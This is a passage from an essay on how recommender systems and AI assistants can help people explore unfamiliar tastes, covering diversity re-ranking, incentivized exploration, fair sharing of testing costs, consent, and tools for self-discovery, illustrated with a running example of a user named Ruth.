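The simplest remedy is to re-rank a list so that similar items don't fill the top of it. One rule scores each song by its relevance minus half its similarity to the songs already on the list. Suppose the folk ballad comes first. Another ballad with the same labels has a similarity of 1 and a relevance of 0.85, so it scores 0.85 − 0.5 = 0.35. The wedding tune has a similarity of only 0.2 and a relevance of 0.7, so it scores 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and takes second place.

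Re-ranking can't help if Romanian music never made it onto the app's initial list of candidates.

A platform can instead reserve some slots for exploration. Su and colleagues at Google did this for new and little-watched videos on one of the largest short-video platforms. An ordinary experiment would have missed much of the benefit, because once one group of users discovers a good video, the recommender can show it to the other group too. The researchers therefore divided the videos as well as the users, so that, for example, 5% of users explored 5% of the videos.

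They then counted how many videos succeeded after leaving the reserved slots. Over three months, exploration led to 48% more videos getting over 10,000 positive responses and 54% more getting over 10 million. So some videos that the ordinary system would not have recommended became very popular once people could see them.

Su and colleagues tested whether users benefit from a larger choice of videos by hiding a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. They suggest that giving people more videos to discover should therefore make them more satisfied. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because hiding videos that already have an audience isn't simply the reverse of finding an audience for unknown ones.

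They also tested a method that needs no reserved slots. The system draws each video's score at random from a range of plausible values, so a video whose score is uncertain sometimes ranks first. Over six weeks, the number of topics that users responded well to rose by 1.25%. The drawback is that some users have to watch the uncertain videos that turn out to be bad.

### Asking a language model for unexpected interests

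Even a recommender built for exploration may make only predictable suggestions. *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2024) explains that such systems usually train on moves between interests that the platform's users have already made. If few folk listeners have gone on to Romanian wedding music, the system is unlikely to suggest it. A language model can connect the two using what people have written about them.

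*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommendation system tested on a video platform with billions of users. A language model reads the titles of videos someone has watched, grouped by similarity, and names the interest behind each group. For each interest, it proposes three new, related ones. The system then picks one existing interest and one new one at random and looks for videos that match them.

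In a live test of more than 30 days, the number of topics people engaged with rose by 0.04%, and the number of people with several lasting topics rose by 0.03%. These effects are tiny, although the researchers note that they add up on such a large platform. To save money, they used a small model that had done worse than a larger one at generating creative interests.

The platform showed videos from new interests 41% less often than those from existing ones, but people were 13.6% more likely to watch them when it did. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the new interests uncover things ordinary recommenders miss. It may also be a selection effect, because if the ranking stage let through only the most promising unfamiliar videos, we would expect those to do well.

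Reported changes are larger in shopping apps. *Bursting Filter Bubble* (2025) describes a language-model system that now runs on Taobao's home page. In tests, it increased the share of serendipitous items that people saw by 5.7%, clicks on them by 29.6% and purchases of them by 27.6%, with little effect on total revenue. Clicks rose much more than exposure, which suggests the system chose more and better surprises.

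On the shopping app Dewu, a similar system increased two measures of novelty by nearly 5%, according to *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025). Once users had responded to the new items, the app's other recommenders picked up those interests too. So the feedback loop that usually narrows recommendations can also spread a new interest.

### Whose surprise is it?

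One objection to designing surprises is that the software still chooses them. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) argues that platforms usually diversify their lists "behind the curtain", so users have no say in it. It proposes using AI to help people look for entirely new topics instead. *RecField* (2026) treats serendipity as an experience rather than a score, and places recommended films in a spatial layout where people can come across them as they browse.

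Another objection is that surprise may serve the company more than the user. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) gives an example from a large Chinese video platform. In 2022, the platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling people to go to sleep. It made these videos more likely to appear between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of its users.

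Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for weeks afterward. The effect is surprisingly large, since only about 18% of the group received a reminder. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some people less celebrity content than they wanted, and that it adjusted its recommendations when those people watched the reminders.

By the usual measures, this discovery was a success, because the system found something that people wanted to watch and hadn't been getting. But watching it also kept them up at night, which the campaign was meant to prevent. A designer who measures only viewing time can't tell whether a surprise was good for anyone.

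Defenders of recommenders reply that people were never very adventurous on their own. A music fan might have gone to the same shelf of a record shop for years. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* offers some support for this, citing research on Facebook in which people's own choices, as well as the algorithm, made the views they saw less varied. But Holtz and colleagues cite research on Spotify in which people's own choices were more varied than what the algorithms played them, and listeners whose tastes became more varied did so by relying less on recommendations. The finding about changing tastes was observational, so perhaps people whose tastes were already widening got bored with the suggestions.

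The better argument for using software to surprise people is that it can recommend things they wouldn't find by chance. Ruth might never find a wedding tune with 40 plays by browsing. The videos that became hits after starting in Google's reserved slots support this argument, as do the MovieLens members who said that films they wouldn't have found themselves had broadened their preferences. But Netflix's recommender most helps moderately popular titles, which viewers might have found anyway.

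I think companies can answer the objection about choice fairly easily by letting people ask for a surprise. The "Something Different" button in Netflix's new tab is a small step in that direction. The objection about engagement is harder to answer because a company has to show that its surprises did more than get clicks.

### Telling a wider taste from an extra click

If Ruth has acquired a taste for Romanian music, she should sometimes look for it when nothing prompts her to. A team could test this by playing Romanian songs to 1,000 randomly chosen folk listeners for a month and none to another 1,000. It would then recommend no Romanian music to either group for three months and count how many people in each search for it.

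Suppose 300 people in the first group finish at least one of the songs. Later, 60 people in that group search for Romanian music, compared with 20 in the other group. The recommendations therefore broadened the tastes of only about 40 people, even though 300 finished a song.

The team has to stop the recommendations because the app might otherwise keep the habit going. People used the platform more after the sleep campaign partly because it showed them different things, so their higher use isn't good evidence that they had changed. The lasting topics in Google's language-model test aren't good evidence of this either, since the platform could keep supplying videos on them.

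A team that doesn't want to stop can borrow a design from *PIE* (2023), which separates the effect of seeing unfamiliar items from the effect of what the system learns from them. One group of users sees unfamiliar items, but the recommender doesn't learn from their responses. Another group sees none, and its recommender doesn't learn from anyone's exploration. If the unfamiliar items are Romanian songs and the first group later searches for Romanian music more than the second, hearing the songs must have made the difference. *PIE* uses this comparison to measure the downside of exploration, but it would also work for measuring changes in taste.

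The Spotify experiment comes closest to such a test. During it, people with personalised suggestions also played 10.5% more podcasts from other parts of the app, such as search and their own libraries, which suggests that some were looking for podcasts themselves. But after the experiment ended, the differences between the groups quickly shrank or disappeared, both on the home page and elsewhere. Most of the extra listening therefore seems to have depended on the suggestions. Two weeks may be too short to form a taste, though, and Spotify varied how prominently the app displayed podcasts over the following months.

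Searches will also miss some discoveries. Ruth might love the wedding tune but never search for it, because she now goes to a weekly Romanian dance night. The team should ask a random sample from both groups what they have started listening to, including outside the app.

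## Sharing the cost of exploration among users

When Ruth plays the Romanian wedding tune to the end, the app can use her response to decide whether to play it to other folk listeners. Similarly, an assistant that serves many people can use one person's response to a restaurant to advise everyone else. But if the dinner is bad, only the person who ate it is worse off.

### Ten people who eat out once

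Ten dinners were enough to make trying the Romanian place worthwhile for Ruth. Suppose instead that ten people with identical tastes each eat out once, one after another. A Thai dinner is still worth 0.6 to each of them, and the Romanian place is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. If they choose on their own, nobody tries the Romanian place, because its average is only 0.5, and the total for the group is 6.0. If an assistant sends one person there first and tells the other nine the result, they can choose the better restaurant, and the expected total is 0.5 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.7.

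That is the same total as when Ruth ate all ten dinners, but she could expect later dinners to make up for a risky first one. Here the tester expects to lose 0.1 and has no later dinner to make up for it, while each of the other nine gains 0.2.

The gain shrinks if tastes differ. Let *m* be the chance that another diner would react as the tester did. If *m* is above 0.6, that diner goes to the Romanian place after a good report and eats Thai after a bad one, so she can expect 0.5*m* + 0.3.

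| Chance that tastes match | Gain for each of the other nine | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 7.70 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 7.25 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 6.80 |
| 70% | 0.05 | 6.35 |
| 60% | 0 | 5.90 |

Below about 62%, the group would do better if nobody went.

An assistant that knows who has similar tastes can send one tester from each group. If seven of the ten share one taste and three share another, the total is 7.4. The seven gain an average of 0.16 each and the three gain 0.10, because fewer people benefit from the smaller group's test. A person whose taste nobody shares gets no help from other people's tests. If the assistant can't tell who belongs to which group, it can still send everyone the same menu of advice, such as Romanian for people who like sour food and Thai for people who don't. *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents* (2019) uses such menus in its model.

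### Getting someone to go first

Assistants can rarely order people to try something, and people who know that an option is probably worse for them will refuse to test it. In *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014) showed that a recommender can often get people to explore by controlling what they know. In their model, people arrive one at a time, choose between two options, and care only about their own result. Only the recommender sees the results of earlier choices.

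In their example, which can be pictured as a choice between two restaurants, the familiar one is equally likely to be worth anything from −1 to 5, and the new one anything from −5 to 5. The familiar one is worth 2 on average and the new one 0, so the first diner goes to the familiar one. If the recommender publishes the result, the second diner tries the new one only if the familiar one scored below 0, which happens one time in six. Otherwise every later diner goes to the familiar one too, even if the new one is much better.

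Now suppose the recommender keeps the familiar place's score secret and suggests the new place to the second diner whenever that score is below 1. From that suggestion, she can infer only that the familiar place scored between −1 and 1. Her expected score for it is therefore 0, the same as for the new place, so she has no reason to refuse. This doubles the chance that somebody tests the new place, to one in three.

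The third diner gets a suggestion to try the new restaurant either because the second diner found it was better, or because the familiar one scored between 1 and 3.23 and nobody has tried the new one yet. He can't tell which, but the suggestion is worth following because it may rest on a real discovery. The fourth diner can test the new restaurant in all the remaining cases, and everyone after that gets the better one. Kremer and colleagues prove that the number of people who end up with the worse option has a limit that doesn't depend on how many users there are, so with enough users the average loss per person is close to zero.

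The method doesn't work on the ten diners if they know their place in line, because it requires that the familiar option might turn out worse than the new one's average, and these diners know that Thai is worth 0.6. It does work if none of them knows whether anyone has gone before. A diner who gets a tip to try the Romanian place is then either the tester or someone following a good report. The tip is right 91% of the time (0.5/0.55), so she should follow it, and the group gets its full 7.7.

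In practice, Ruth can often guess that she is early, because the restaurant has balloons in the window and no reviews. She also has to trust the recommender, sometimes for very little benefit. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (2026) gives a three-person example in which the second person gains an average of only 0.0005, on a scale from 0 to 1, by following the advice to explore, so anyone with the slightest doubt about the recommender would ignore that advice.

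Some companies do send users to try options so that the company can learn about them. According to Kremer and colleagues, the president of the navigation company Waze admitted that Waze sometimes recommends a route because it has no information about that route. The driver's speed then helps later drivers. Kremer and colleagues add that Waze has to be careful how often it does this, or drivers will stop using it.

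They also give an example of how full disclosure can do harm. An Israeli court ordered the government to publish the results of child liver transplants in public hospitals. The results were far from statistically significant, but parents overwhelmingly chose to go abroad, and the operations almost stopped in Israel. Nobody could then learn whether the hospitals were good. Still, few people would want the government to hide those results from a parent so that surgeons could get more practice.

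### How much to oversell a new item

Che and Hörner (2018), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, asked how often a recommender designed to do the best for its users should recommend a new product without good evidence for it. They call this "spamming". The best policy is to spam very little just after release, spam more as time passes, and stop once the product looks bad enough.

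Waiting makes sense even though a recommender knows least at the start, because users know that hardly anyone has tried the product and so have little reason to believe an early recommendation. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the assistant has learned that the Romanian place is good, a 1% chance that it has learned that it is bad, and a 98% chance that it has learned nothing, in which case the odds are still even. If the assistant has learned that the place is good, it recommends it to everyone. If it has learned nothing, it can recommend the place to only about 4% of diners before the chance that a recommendation is right falls below 60% and people go back to Thai. Once the chances that it has learned the place is good or bad have each risen to 5%, an assistant that has learned nothing can recommend it to about 22%.

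This policy assumes that the recommender acts in users' interests. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz, 2025) instead models a profit-maximising firm that decides whether to recommend a new product to a consumer. Ruth sees the same message from either kind of recommender, so she can't tell whether she is helping other diners or a company that earns a commission.

### Who ends up doing the testing

An assistant designed to minimize lost enjoyment will give trials to whoever has least to lose, often a newcomer. If Ruth has just moved to the city and her usual dinner is worth only 0.55, a trial loses her 0.05 instead of 0.1. The assistant also has little information about her taste, so anything it suggests is partly a guess. Choosing her is fairer than it looks, because she may have years of dinners in which to use what she learns. But it would be hard to defend repeatedly choosing her because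 her dinners were still bad.

People with minority tastes can also lose out because apps have only a few slots on their front pages. *Ethical Bandits* (2017) argues that, without data on individual users, learning algorithms will fill those slots with what the majority likes. The more such an algorithm learns, the worse it serves everyone else.

The majority's data can even make recommendations worse for the minority. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) shows this with an example inspired by driving directions. Suppose most drivers can reach only the north bridge, a few can reach only the south bridge, and a few can use either. The app gives a bonus to whichever bridge it has less data on, as in the upper confidence bound formula. The majority supplies plenty of data on the north bridge, so the app keeps sending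 drivers who can use either bridge to the south one. If the south bridge is slightly slower, those drivers repeatedly lose time. Without the majority, the app would have sent them north.

In the example, the minority's total loss grows with the square root of the number of users if the majority is present, but stays below a fixed limit if it isn't. If the south bridge is faster, the majority's presence helps the minority. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always give the minority the better of the two results. The problem practically disappears if users and options vary enough, because the app can then learn what it needs by always recommending whatever looks best.

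This harm is more a risk than an expected result. In *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, Baek and Farias (2021) point out that it depends on choosing two bridges so similar that the app can't tell them apart with the number of trips it has. If the same drivers kept using the same two bridges indefinitely, the majority's data could only help.

Exploration can also hurt the makers of new items, although they need it more than anyone. If the tester's report is wrong one time in five, a good restaurant has a one-in-five chance of losing nine customers because of a single dinner. The diners have no reason to send a second tester after a bad report, because that person would expect to lose 0.4 and the rest would gain too little to make up for it. A platform that wants to be fair to restaurants will have to arrange more trials than its diners would choose.

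### Letting other people do it

Ruth's neighbour reads every review and never goes to a restaurant in its first month. If others test the Romanian place, he can expect 0.8 from his dinner, compared with 0.5 for going first. If everyone copies him, nobody tests it and they all get 0.6.

Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2018), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, worked out how well a free rider can do. A person who learns alone with a good method keeps losing a little by testing worse options, and the total loss grows with the logarithm of the number of choices made. A free rider who can see what such a person does can keep his own total loss below a fixed limit, however long he keeps choosing. The paper also describes an economic model by Bolton and Harris in which people have a selfish reason to explore, because one person's risky choices can help everyone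 reach the right conclusion sooner.

An assistant makes free riding easier, since the neighbour no longer has to read the reviews. It also makes free riding harder to object to, because he may not know that anyone tested the restaurant for him. And some people, such as diners with serious allergies, have a good reason to wait for other people's reports instead of taking a turn.

### A fair division between two groups

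Baek and Farias propose a rule for dividing the testing between groups. It takes what each group would lose if it had to learn alone, subtracts what it loses when they share information, and calls the difference the group's saving. The fair division is the one that makes the product of the savings as large as possible:

maximise (*A*'s loss alone − *A*'s loss when sharing) × (*B*'s loss alone − *B*'s loss when sharing)

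The rule comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining. It multiplies the groups' savings together, so it never selects a division that leaves one group with nothing if both can gain.

They illustrate the problem with two equally large groups that share one untested option, which we can treat as a restaurant. Group A's favourite restaurant is worth 0.5 and group B's is worth 0.7. The new place is worth 0 on average, but nobody knows this yet, and single visits are noisy. To be sure enough that it is worse than its favourite, a group needs about

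(2 / gap²) × ln(number of visits by everyone)

test visits. That makes 8 units of testing for A and 4.1 for B, where a unit is the logarithm in the formula. B needs less because a bigger gap is easier to detect. If they share results, 8 units are enough for both.

| Who tests | A's loss | B's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group alone | 4.0 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| Only A, with shared results | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
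| Fair division | 3.0 | 1.4 | 4.4 |

The total loss is smallest when only A's members are sent, because they lose 0.5 from a bad dinner and B's members lose 0.7. But A then gains nothing from sharing, even though its dinners were already worse. Baek and Farias prove more generally that any method that minimises the total loss gives no saving to the group whose best option is worst.

Under the fair rule, group A does about 74% of the testing and group B about 26%. Each group saves half of the most it could save without leaving the other worse off than it would be alone. The total loss rises by 10% in this calculation and rose by 4.7% in the paper's simulation of 3,000 visits.

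Baek and Farias also applied the rule to data on 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose varies up to tenfold between patients. They calculated how much the losses of three racial groups would fall if doctors learned the right doses from all of them together. Under the method with the smallest total loss, the groups' losses fell by 23.7, 69.2 and 7.6. Under the fair rule, they fell by 25.6, 49.4 and 24.6, so the worst-off group's reduction more than tripled while the total reduction shrank by less than 1%.

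Fairness sometimes reduces the total saving by more than this. The typical loss was about 7% in random examples with three groups, but 33% in examples where one group could use every option and the others only two, and 52% with 50 groups. The rule also takes the groups as given, so a designer who divides users by age may miss that newcomers of every age are doing most of the testing.

### Asking, paying and taking turns

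Dividing the testing fairly doesn't settle whether an assistant may test things on people at all. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) raised this question about systems that run experiments on their own, and presented three principles: protect users' autonomy, minimise their risk, and distribute the risk fairly. They were particularly concerned about transport and healthcare, which large populations depend on. *Workshop on the Ethics of Online Experimentation* notes that a test meant only to improve software is still an experiment on people if it changes what they experience.

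Companies could ask users for consent, but asking before every experiment would be impractical. Meyer (2018), in *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study*, reports that Google was already running 100 to 200 experiments a day in 2011. The blogger jefftk (2019), in *Experiments and Consent*, notes that organisations outside medicine and academia don't customarily ask for consent. Being customary doesn't justify the practice, but if a company never tested anything, its users would be left with its first guesses.

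Asking once, in advance, is more promising. Before the ten diners know who will go first, each can expect 0.77 from a scheme that picks the tester by lot, compared with 0.6 without it, so all of them have a selfish reason to agree. The person picked may regret agreeing, so the assistant should let her refuse and can then ask someone else.

This kind of consent doesn't require the assistant to reveal everything. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) explains that informed consent in medical trials requires researchers to reveal some information about the trial but not all of it. *Exploration and Incentivizing Participation in Clinical Trials* (2022) adds that researchers normally keep a trial's running results from patients and fix its design beforehand. Patients know about this secrecy and agree to it, but Ruth usually hasn't agreed to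 anything similar when her phone suggests a restaurant.

The assistant could go further and tell her when a particular suggestion is a test. People seem to want this openness. Straub reports in *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats* that nearly 40% of users cared most about transparency in experiments on social media, more than chose any other factor. But the method of Kremer and colleagues would then fail, because it depends on users not knowing whether they are the testers. If the ten diners knew, the tester would expect 0.5 from the suggestion and eat Thai instead.

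A voucher worth slightly more than 0.1 would solve this by persuading the tester, and the other nine could fund it by giving up just over 0.01 each. To make everyone equally well off, they would give up 0.03 each and she would get 0.27. Kremer and colleagues note that a recommender with a limited budget should spend it all on the first person it asks to explore, because later users will follow the recommendations without being paid.

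Vouchers appeal most to people who are short of money, so poorer users may end up eating most of the bad dinners. Asking for volunteers avoids this, and adventurous eaters may enjoy going first. But their reports are less useful if cautious diners don't share their tastes, and at a 60% match the reports are no use to the others.

Taking turns works well when the same people benefit repeatedly. Suppose the ten are colleagues who visit a different town each month, and every town has a Thai restaurant and an untested Romanian one. If each colleague goes first once, they each expect to lose 0.1 in that month and gain 0.2 in each of the other nine, for a net gain of 1.7, so nobody needs a voucher. But a user who deletes the app after her turn has taken the expected loss without getting any of the later gains, so an assistant shouldn't start newcomers with their turn.

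None of this makes a dangerous test acceptable. *Incentivizing Compliance with Algorithmic Instruments* (2021) warns that recommending an unknown treatment could put undue risk on one person for the benefit of society, which may violate a doctor's duty to do no harm. An assistant that maximised total benefit wouldn't prevent this. If a million users each gained 0.2 points, it would accept a trial that lost the tester nearly 200,000 points on average. The limit on what one person may risk therefore has to stay the same however many others would benefit. *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) similarly says that experiments that adjust as they go still need informed consent and a favourable balance of risk and benefit for every option.

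For restaurants, the assistant can combine these remedies fairly easily. When Ruth signs up, it asks whether she is willing to go first now and then, and it leaves her out of any test that her allergies make risky. When her turn comes, it tells her that nobody with her taste has tried the Romanian place, that she has about an even chance of liking it, and that dessert is free if she goes. It doesn't show her a predicted rating, so its guess doesn't influence her report.

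## Building tools that help people test their own tastes

When Ruth is the first to try the Romanian restaurant, the assistant hides its predicted rating so that other diners get an honest report. Hiding it can help Ruth too. If she guesses how much she will like the dinner, eats it and then compares her rating with her guess, she learns something about her taste and about how well she knows it. The assistant can save her time by finding things for her to try and recording her guesses and ratings, but she does the tasting and judging herself.

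### Questions, examples and explanations

An assistant that wants to know what someone likes usually asks. Saracay and colleagues built a model of users, called CoPref, in which asking often fails. A CoPref user starts with opinions about only a few features. She forms an opinion about another feature only if the assistant brings it up in a way that suits it. Suppose Ruth wants an evening class:

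| What the assistant does | Features it can settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a question | Search | Which evenings is she free? |
| Shows examples | Search and experience | Clips of two choirs, one singing Bach and one singing pop |
| Explains something | Search and credence | What "sight-reading required" would mean for her |

In a study of sweater shoppers, people usually stated a preference after getting the examples or explanation they asked for. Of the 25 participants, 44% asked for both kinds of help at some point, and the rest asked for only one. Participants mostly asked for explanations of a few technical features, such as shoulder style.

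The participants were mostly young people recruited by word of mouth, so the exact shares may differ in other groups. Also, nobody was asked the same question again without the examples, so some people may have answered because the form asked again rather than because the examples taught them anything.

### Shopping for someone who isn't sure

Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a test of how well shopping assistants cope with such users. It has 300 simulated customers, based on real people's records from the clothing shop H&M, MovieLens and the book site Goodreads. Each customer's target is the last item the real person bought or rated highly, and the assistant doesn't know what it is. Over up to five turns of conversation, the assistant can ask 20 questions and show 10 items. It then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The customer picks one of them, using only the preferences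 she has formed by then, and the assistant succeeds if she picks the target.

Finding the right item is therefore not enough. Suppose an assistant recommends five evening classes to Ruth, who has opinions only about price and day. If three of them fit both, including the one that would suit her best, she has a one-in-three chance of picking the right one. If the assistant has also helped her realise that she wants to sing without reading music, and only one class offers that, she will pick it.

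Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it got all the customer's preferences at the start, but customers picked the target only 27.6% of the time when it had to draw out those preferences in conversation. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% with customers who could answer any question, and 27.7% with customers who sometimes needed examples or explanations. No model scored above 56% in any of the three shops.

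On average, none of the five models helped customers form more than 54% of the preferences they could have had. All of them asked questions and showed examples, but none volunteered explanations of technical features. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm something customers had already said, and in 37% of conversations it stopped talking after two turns and started searching.

When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of its examples with full ones from the catalogue, the share of preferences that customers formed rose from 44% to 61%, and success rose from 36% to 46%. Giving two models the customers' past purchases or ratings brought no significant improvement. So an assistant helping Ruth choose a choir may gain more by describing three choirs in full than by reading another year of her card statements.

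Newer models may do better, and the simulation is rough. A simulated customer forms a preference as soon as the assistant mentions a feature in the right way, which is faster than most people do. The researchers also inferred from past purchases which features need explaining, and some of the results are odd. For example, all 100 simulated readers need an explanation before they can care who wrote a book. A customer who picks another of the five items also counts as a failure, though a real customer might love that item. So the scores are a poor guide to how often real shoppers are disappointed. The models' habit of asking without explaining is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how the simulated customers choose.

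### Recommenders for self-actualisation

In 2016 Bart Knijnenburg and colleagues proposed recommenders for "self-actualisation", a term psychologists use for developing one's potential. According to *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)* (2024), these systems would help people develop and understand their own tastes, and support their decisions instead of replacing them.

*Beyond the top-N* (2018) proposes adding four lists to the usual list of items that the system expects a user to like best. The new lists are meant to help the system learn more about the user and the user learn more about herself. For example, one list could contain items the system is unsure about. If the system predicts that Ruth will rate one song between 3.8 and 4.2 and another anywhere from 1 to 5, she and the system will both learn more from the second song. Songs like that will also disappoint her more often,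 so they belong on a list she opens when she is in the mood to explore.

The proposal deserves stronger evidence than it has. *Testing a Recommender System for Self-Actualization* is a research plan and reports no results. *RS4Good* describes one finding, that news readers' intention to read an article depended on whether their goal was to broaden their horizons or to discover the unexplored. A tool should therefore ask what someone hopes to get from exploring. *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) argues more generally that recommenders should use what users say as well as what they do.

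### Exploring a new kind of music

Researchers have tested exploration tools most thoroughly with music. Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users’ music genre exploration behavior*, had Spotify users choose an unfamiliar genre and explore it in four sessions over six weeks. Of the 338 people who completed the first two sessions, 251 completed all four. From the second session on, they had a slider that set how personal their playlist was. The tool scored each song in the genre as

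score = *w* × match with the listener's taste + (1 − *w*) × how typical it is of the genre

Suppose Ruth is exploring jazz. One song scores 0.9 for matching her taste and 0.3 for being typical of jazz. Another scores 0.4 for taste and 0.9 for typicality. If *w*, the weight given to taste, is 0.8, the first song ranks higher, with a combined score of 0.78 against 0.50. If *w* is 0.2, the second ranks higher, with 0.80 against 0.42.

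The researchers randomly set *w* to 0.8 or 0.2 for each person's first playlist. People given the more typical playlist also set their slider to a less personal position in the next session, but the difference faded after that as people tried various settings. This suggests that a default needn't have a lasting effect on people who can easily change it. In an earlier study by the same researchers, defaults also influenced how far people explored, but that study lasted only one session, and people rated playlists without first listening to them for a week.

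After six weeks, people's most-played tracks had moved closer to the genre they had chosen. The distance fell by 0.034 on average, from starting distances that ranged from about 0 to 1. It fell more for people whose first playlist had been typical of the genre.

That is a small shift, and Liang and Willemsen say they can't tell whether their tool caused it. They had no comparison group without the tool. They had also asked people to listen to the playlists, so people may have played some of the new favourites only because they were asked to. They would have needed to check again some months after the last playlist to find out whether a taste had formed. A longer study, *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022), gave 110 people daily recommendations of electronic music for 12 weeks and linked more diverse recommendations to greater openness to the genre.

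Tools can also lead people to a genre step by step. In *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences*, Nonnemaker, Isufaj and colleagues (2025) built chains of similar songs that led from music a person already liked to a genre they wanted to know. Each participant heard 120 songs in six steps. One group got songs from the new genre immediately, and two groups moved towards it gradually.

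| | New genre at once (6 people) | Gradual steps (15 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Songs liked, out of 120 | 14 | 45 |
| Share of new-genre songs liked | 12% | 34% |
| Liking for the genre at the end (1 to 7) | 1.9 | 4.9 |

The first row is an unfair comparison, because the gradual groups started with songs close to what they already liked. The other two rows are more informative. People who started with the new genre at first said they liked it more than the others did, but they soon stopped liking it.

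For one of the gradual groups, the software also learned from each like and dislike. It first gave every chain an estimated 1/2 chance of pleasing the listener. If she liked a song, the estimate for its chain rose to 2/3, and the estimate for a chain whose song at that step was half as similar rose to 0.6. This group liked slightly more songs than the gradual group without this feedback, 48 compared with 42, but with so few people the difference wasn't significant.

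The two experiments seem to disagree. Liang and Willemsen found that people exploring a distant genre were happier with typical songs than with personalised ones, while Nonnemaker and colleagues found that starting with typical songs put people off. But the personalised playlists in the first experiment contained only songs from the new genre, whereas the gradual chains in the second began outside it. The second experiment was also tiny, and nine of the 30 people who began it dropped out. A sensible tool would offer both routes and let Ruth switch if she is bored or lost.

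### Profiles that people can read and correct

An older experiment suggests that people like to see and adjust how a recommender works. According to Knijnenburg's page *User Experience of Recommender Systems*, users of the recommender TasteWeights understood it better, felt more in control and were more satisfied when they could inspect how it reached its recommendations. Being able to change how much weight it gave to particular items and friends had the same benefits. People's edits can also make predictions more accurate, as *From Weights to Words* found.

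For someone still learning what she likes, a profile needs more than an edit button. If it lists "dislikes jazz" and Ruth deletes that, she may be correcting an error or just hoping to become a jazz fan. A better profile would keep her guesses apart from her experience:

| Entry | Basis | Ruth's note |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoys singing with others | Two evenings, rated 8 and 7 | Yes, if nobody makes me sing alone |
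| Probably dislikes jazz | Skipped three songs | I was cooking. Try again |
| Would love pottery | Her own guess, never tried | |

The second row shows why she should see the evidence as well as the conclusion, since only she knows why she skipped the songs. Entries should also expire. If the assistant recorded "probably dislikes jazz" three years ago and has played her no jazz since, the entry reflects the assistant's habits more than her taste.

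### A procedure for testing a taste

Together, these ideas form a procedure that an assistant could follow for any low-stakes, reversible choice. The full procedure is a proposal, though earlier experiments support parts of it.

1. Ask Ruth how much she expects to like something, and why, before she sees any prediction. The assistant saves its own forecast without showing it. Since MovieLens members ignored nearly all such prompts, the assistant should ask only about things she is about to try.
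2. Choose trials that are cheap and different from each other. A taster evening is better than a ten-week course.
3. Have her rate the experience soon afterwards, and note what she liked and what spoiled it. Only then show her both forecasts.
4. After a few trials, suggest an explanation for her surprises and a further trial that could prove it wrong. She can reject the explanation or write her own first.
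5. Do less each time. Once she can choose good trials and make sense of them herself, the assistant should stop unless she asks for help.

The fourth step needs the most care because four evenings are very little evidence, and a fluent explanation can persuade people whether or not it is true, as the simulated future selves did.

### Ruth looks for a hobby

Suppose Ruth has Tuesday evenings free and wants a hobby. She guesses that she would love pottery. The ratings below are invented and run from 0 to 10.

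| Week | Activity | Done together? | Makes an object? | Ruth's forecast | Assistant's forecast | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choir | Yes | No | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | Pottery | No | Yes | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | Climbing in pairs | Yes | No | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | Life drawing | No | Yes | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 | Quilting circle | Yes | Yes | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| 6 | Choir again | Yes | No | 8 | 8 | 7 |

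In the first four weeks, Ruth's forecasts were off by 2.75 points on average and the assistant's by 2. She would have signed up for pottery based on her own forecast and for life drawing based on the assistant's, and she gave both a 5.

By week four, Ruth has preferred the two activities she did with other people, although she expected to prefer the two she would do alone. This has at least three possible explanations. She may enjoy company more than she thought. The solitary activities were also the only crafts, so she may dislike making objects. Or her guesses may be noisy, in which case the highest will tend to be too high and the lowest too low, whatever the activity.

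The assistant points this out and suggests looking for a craft that people do together. Ruth finds a quilting circle, predicts she'll rate it 7, and rates it 8 afterward. If she disliked making objects, she would probably have enjoyed it less, and if her predictions were only noisy, her rating would more likely have been lower than a prediction that high. So company is now the best explanation, although the quilters may have been unusually good fun that evening.

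In week six she decides to go back to the choir to check that the first evening wasn't a fluke, and the assistant only records her ratings. One new activity isn't enough to show that she now predicts better than the assistant, even though she missed by 1 in week five and it missed by 2. Week six was an easier test because she had been to the choir before.

The procedure favors activities that are fun from the first evening. Ruth might have rated pottery an 8 once her bowls stopped collapsing. If she notes that the collapsing bowls spoiled the evening, she should try again before giving up, perhaps with a teacher. More practice won't help if she notes that she missed having someone to talk to.

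After week six, the assistant stops sending suggestions. Two months later, it could ask her once whether she still goes to the choir and whether she has tried anything else.

### How to tell that the tool is failing

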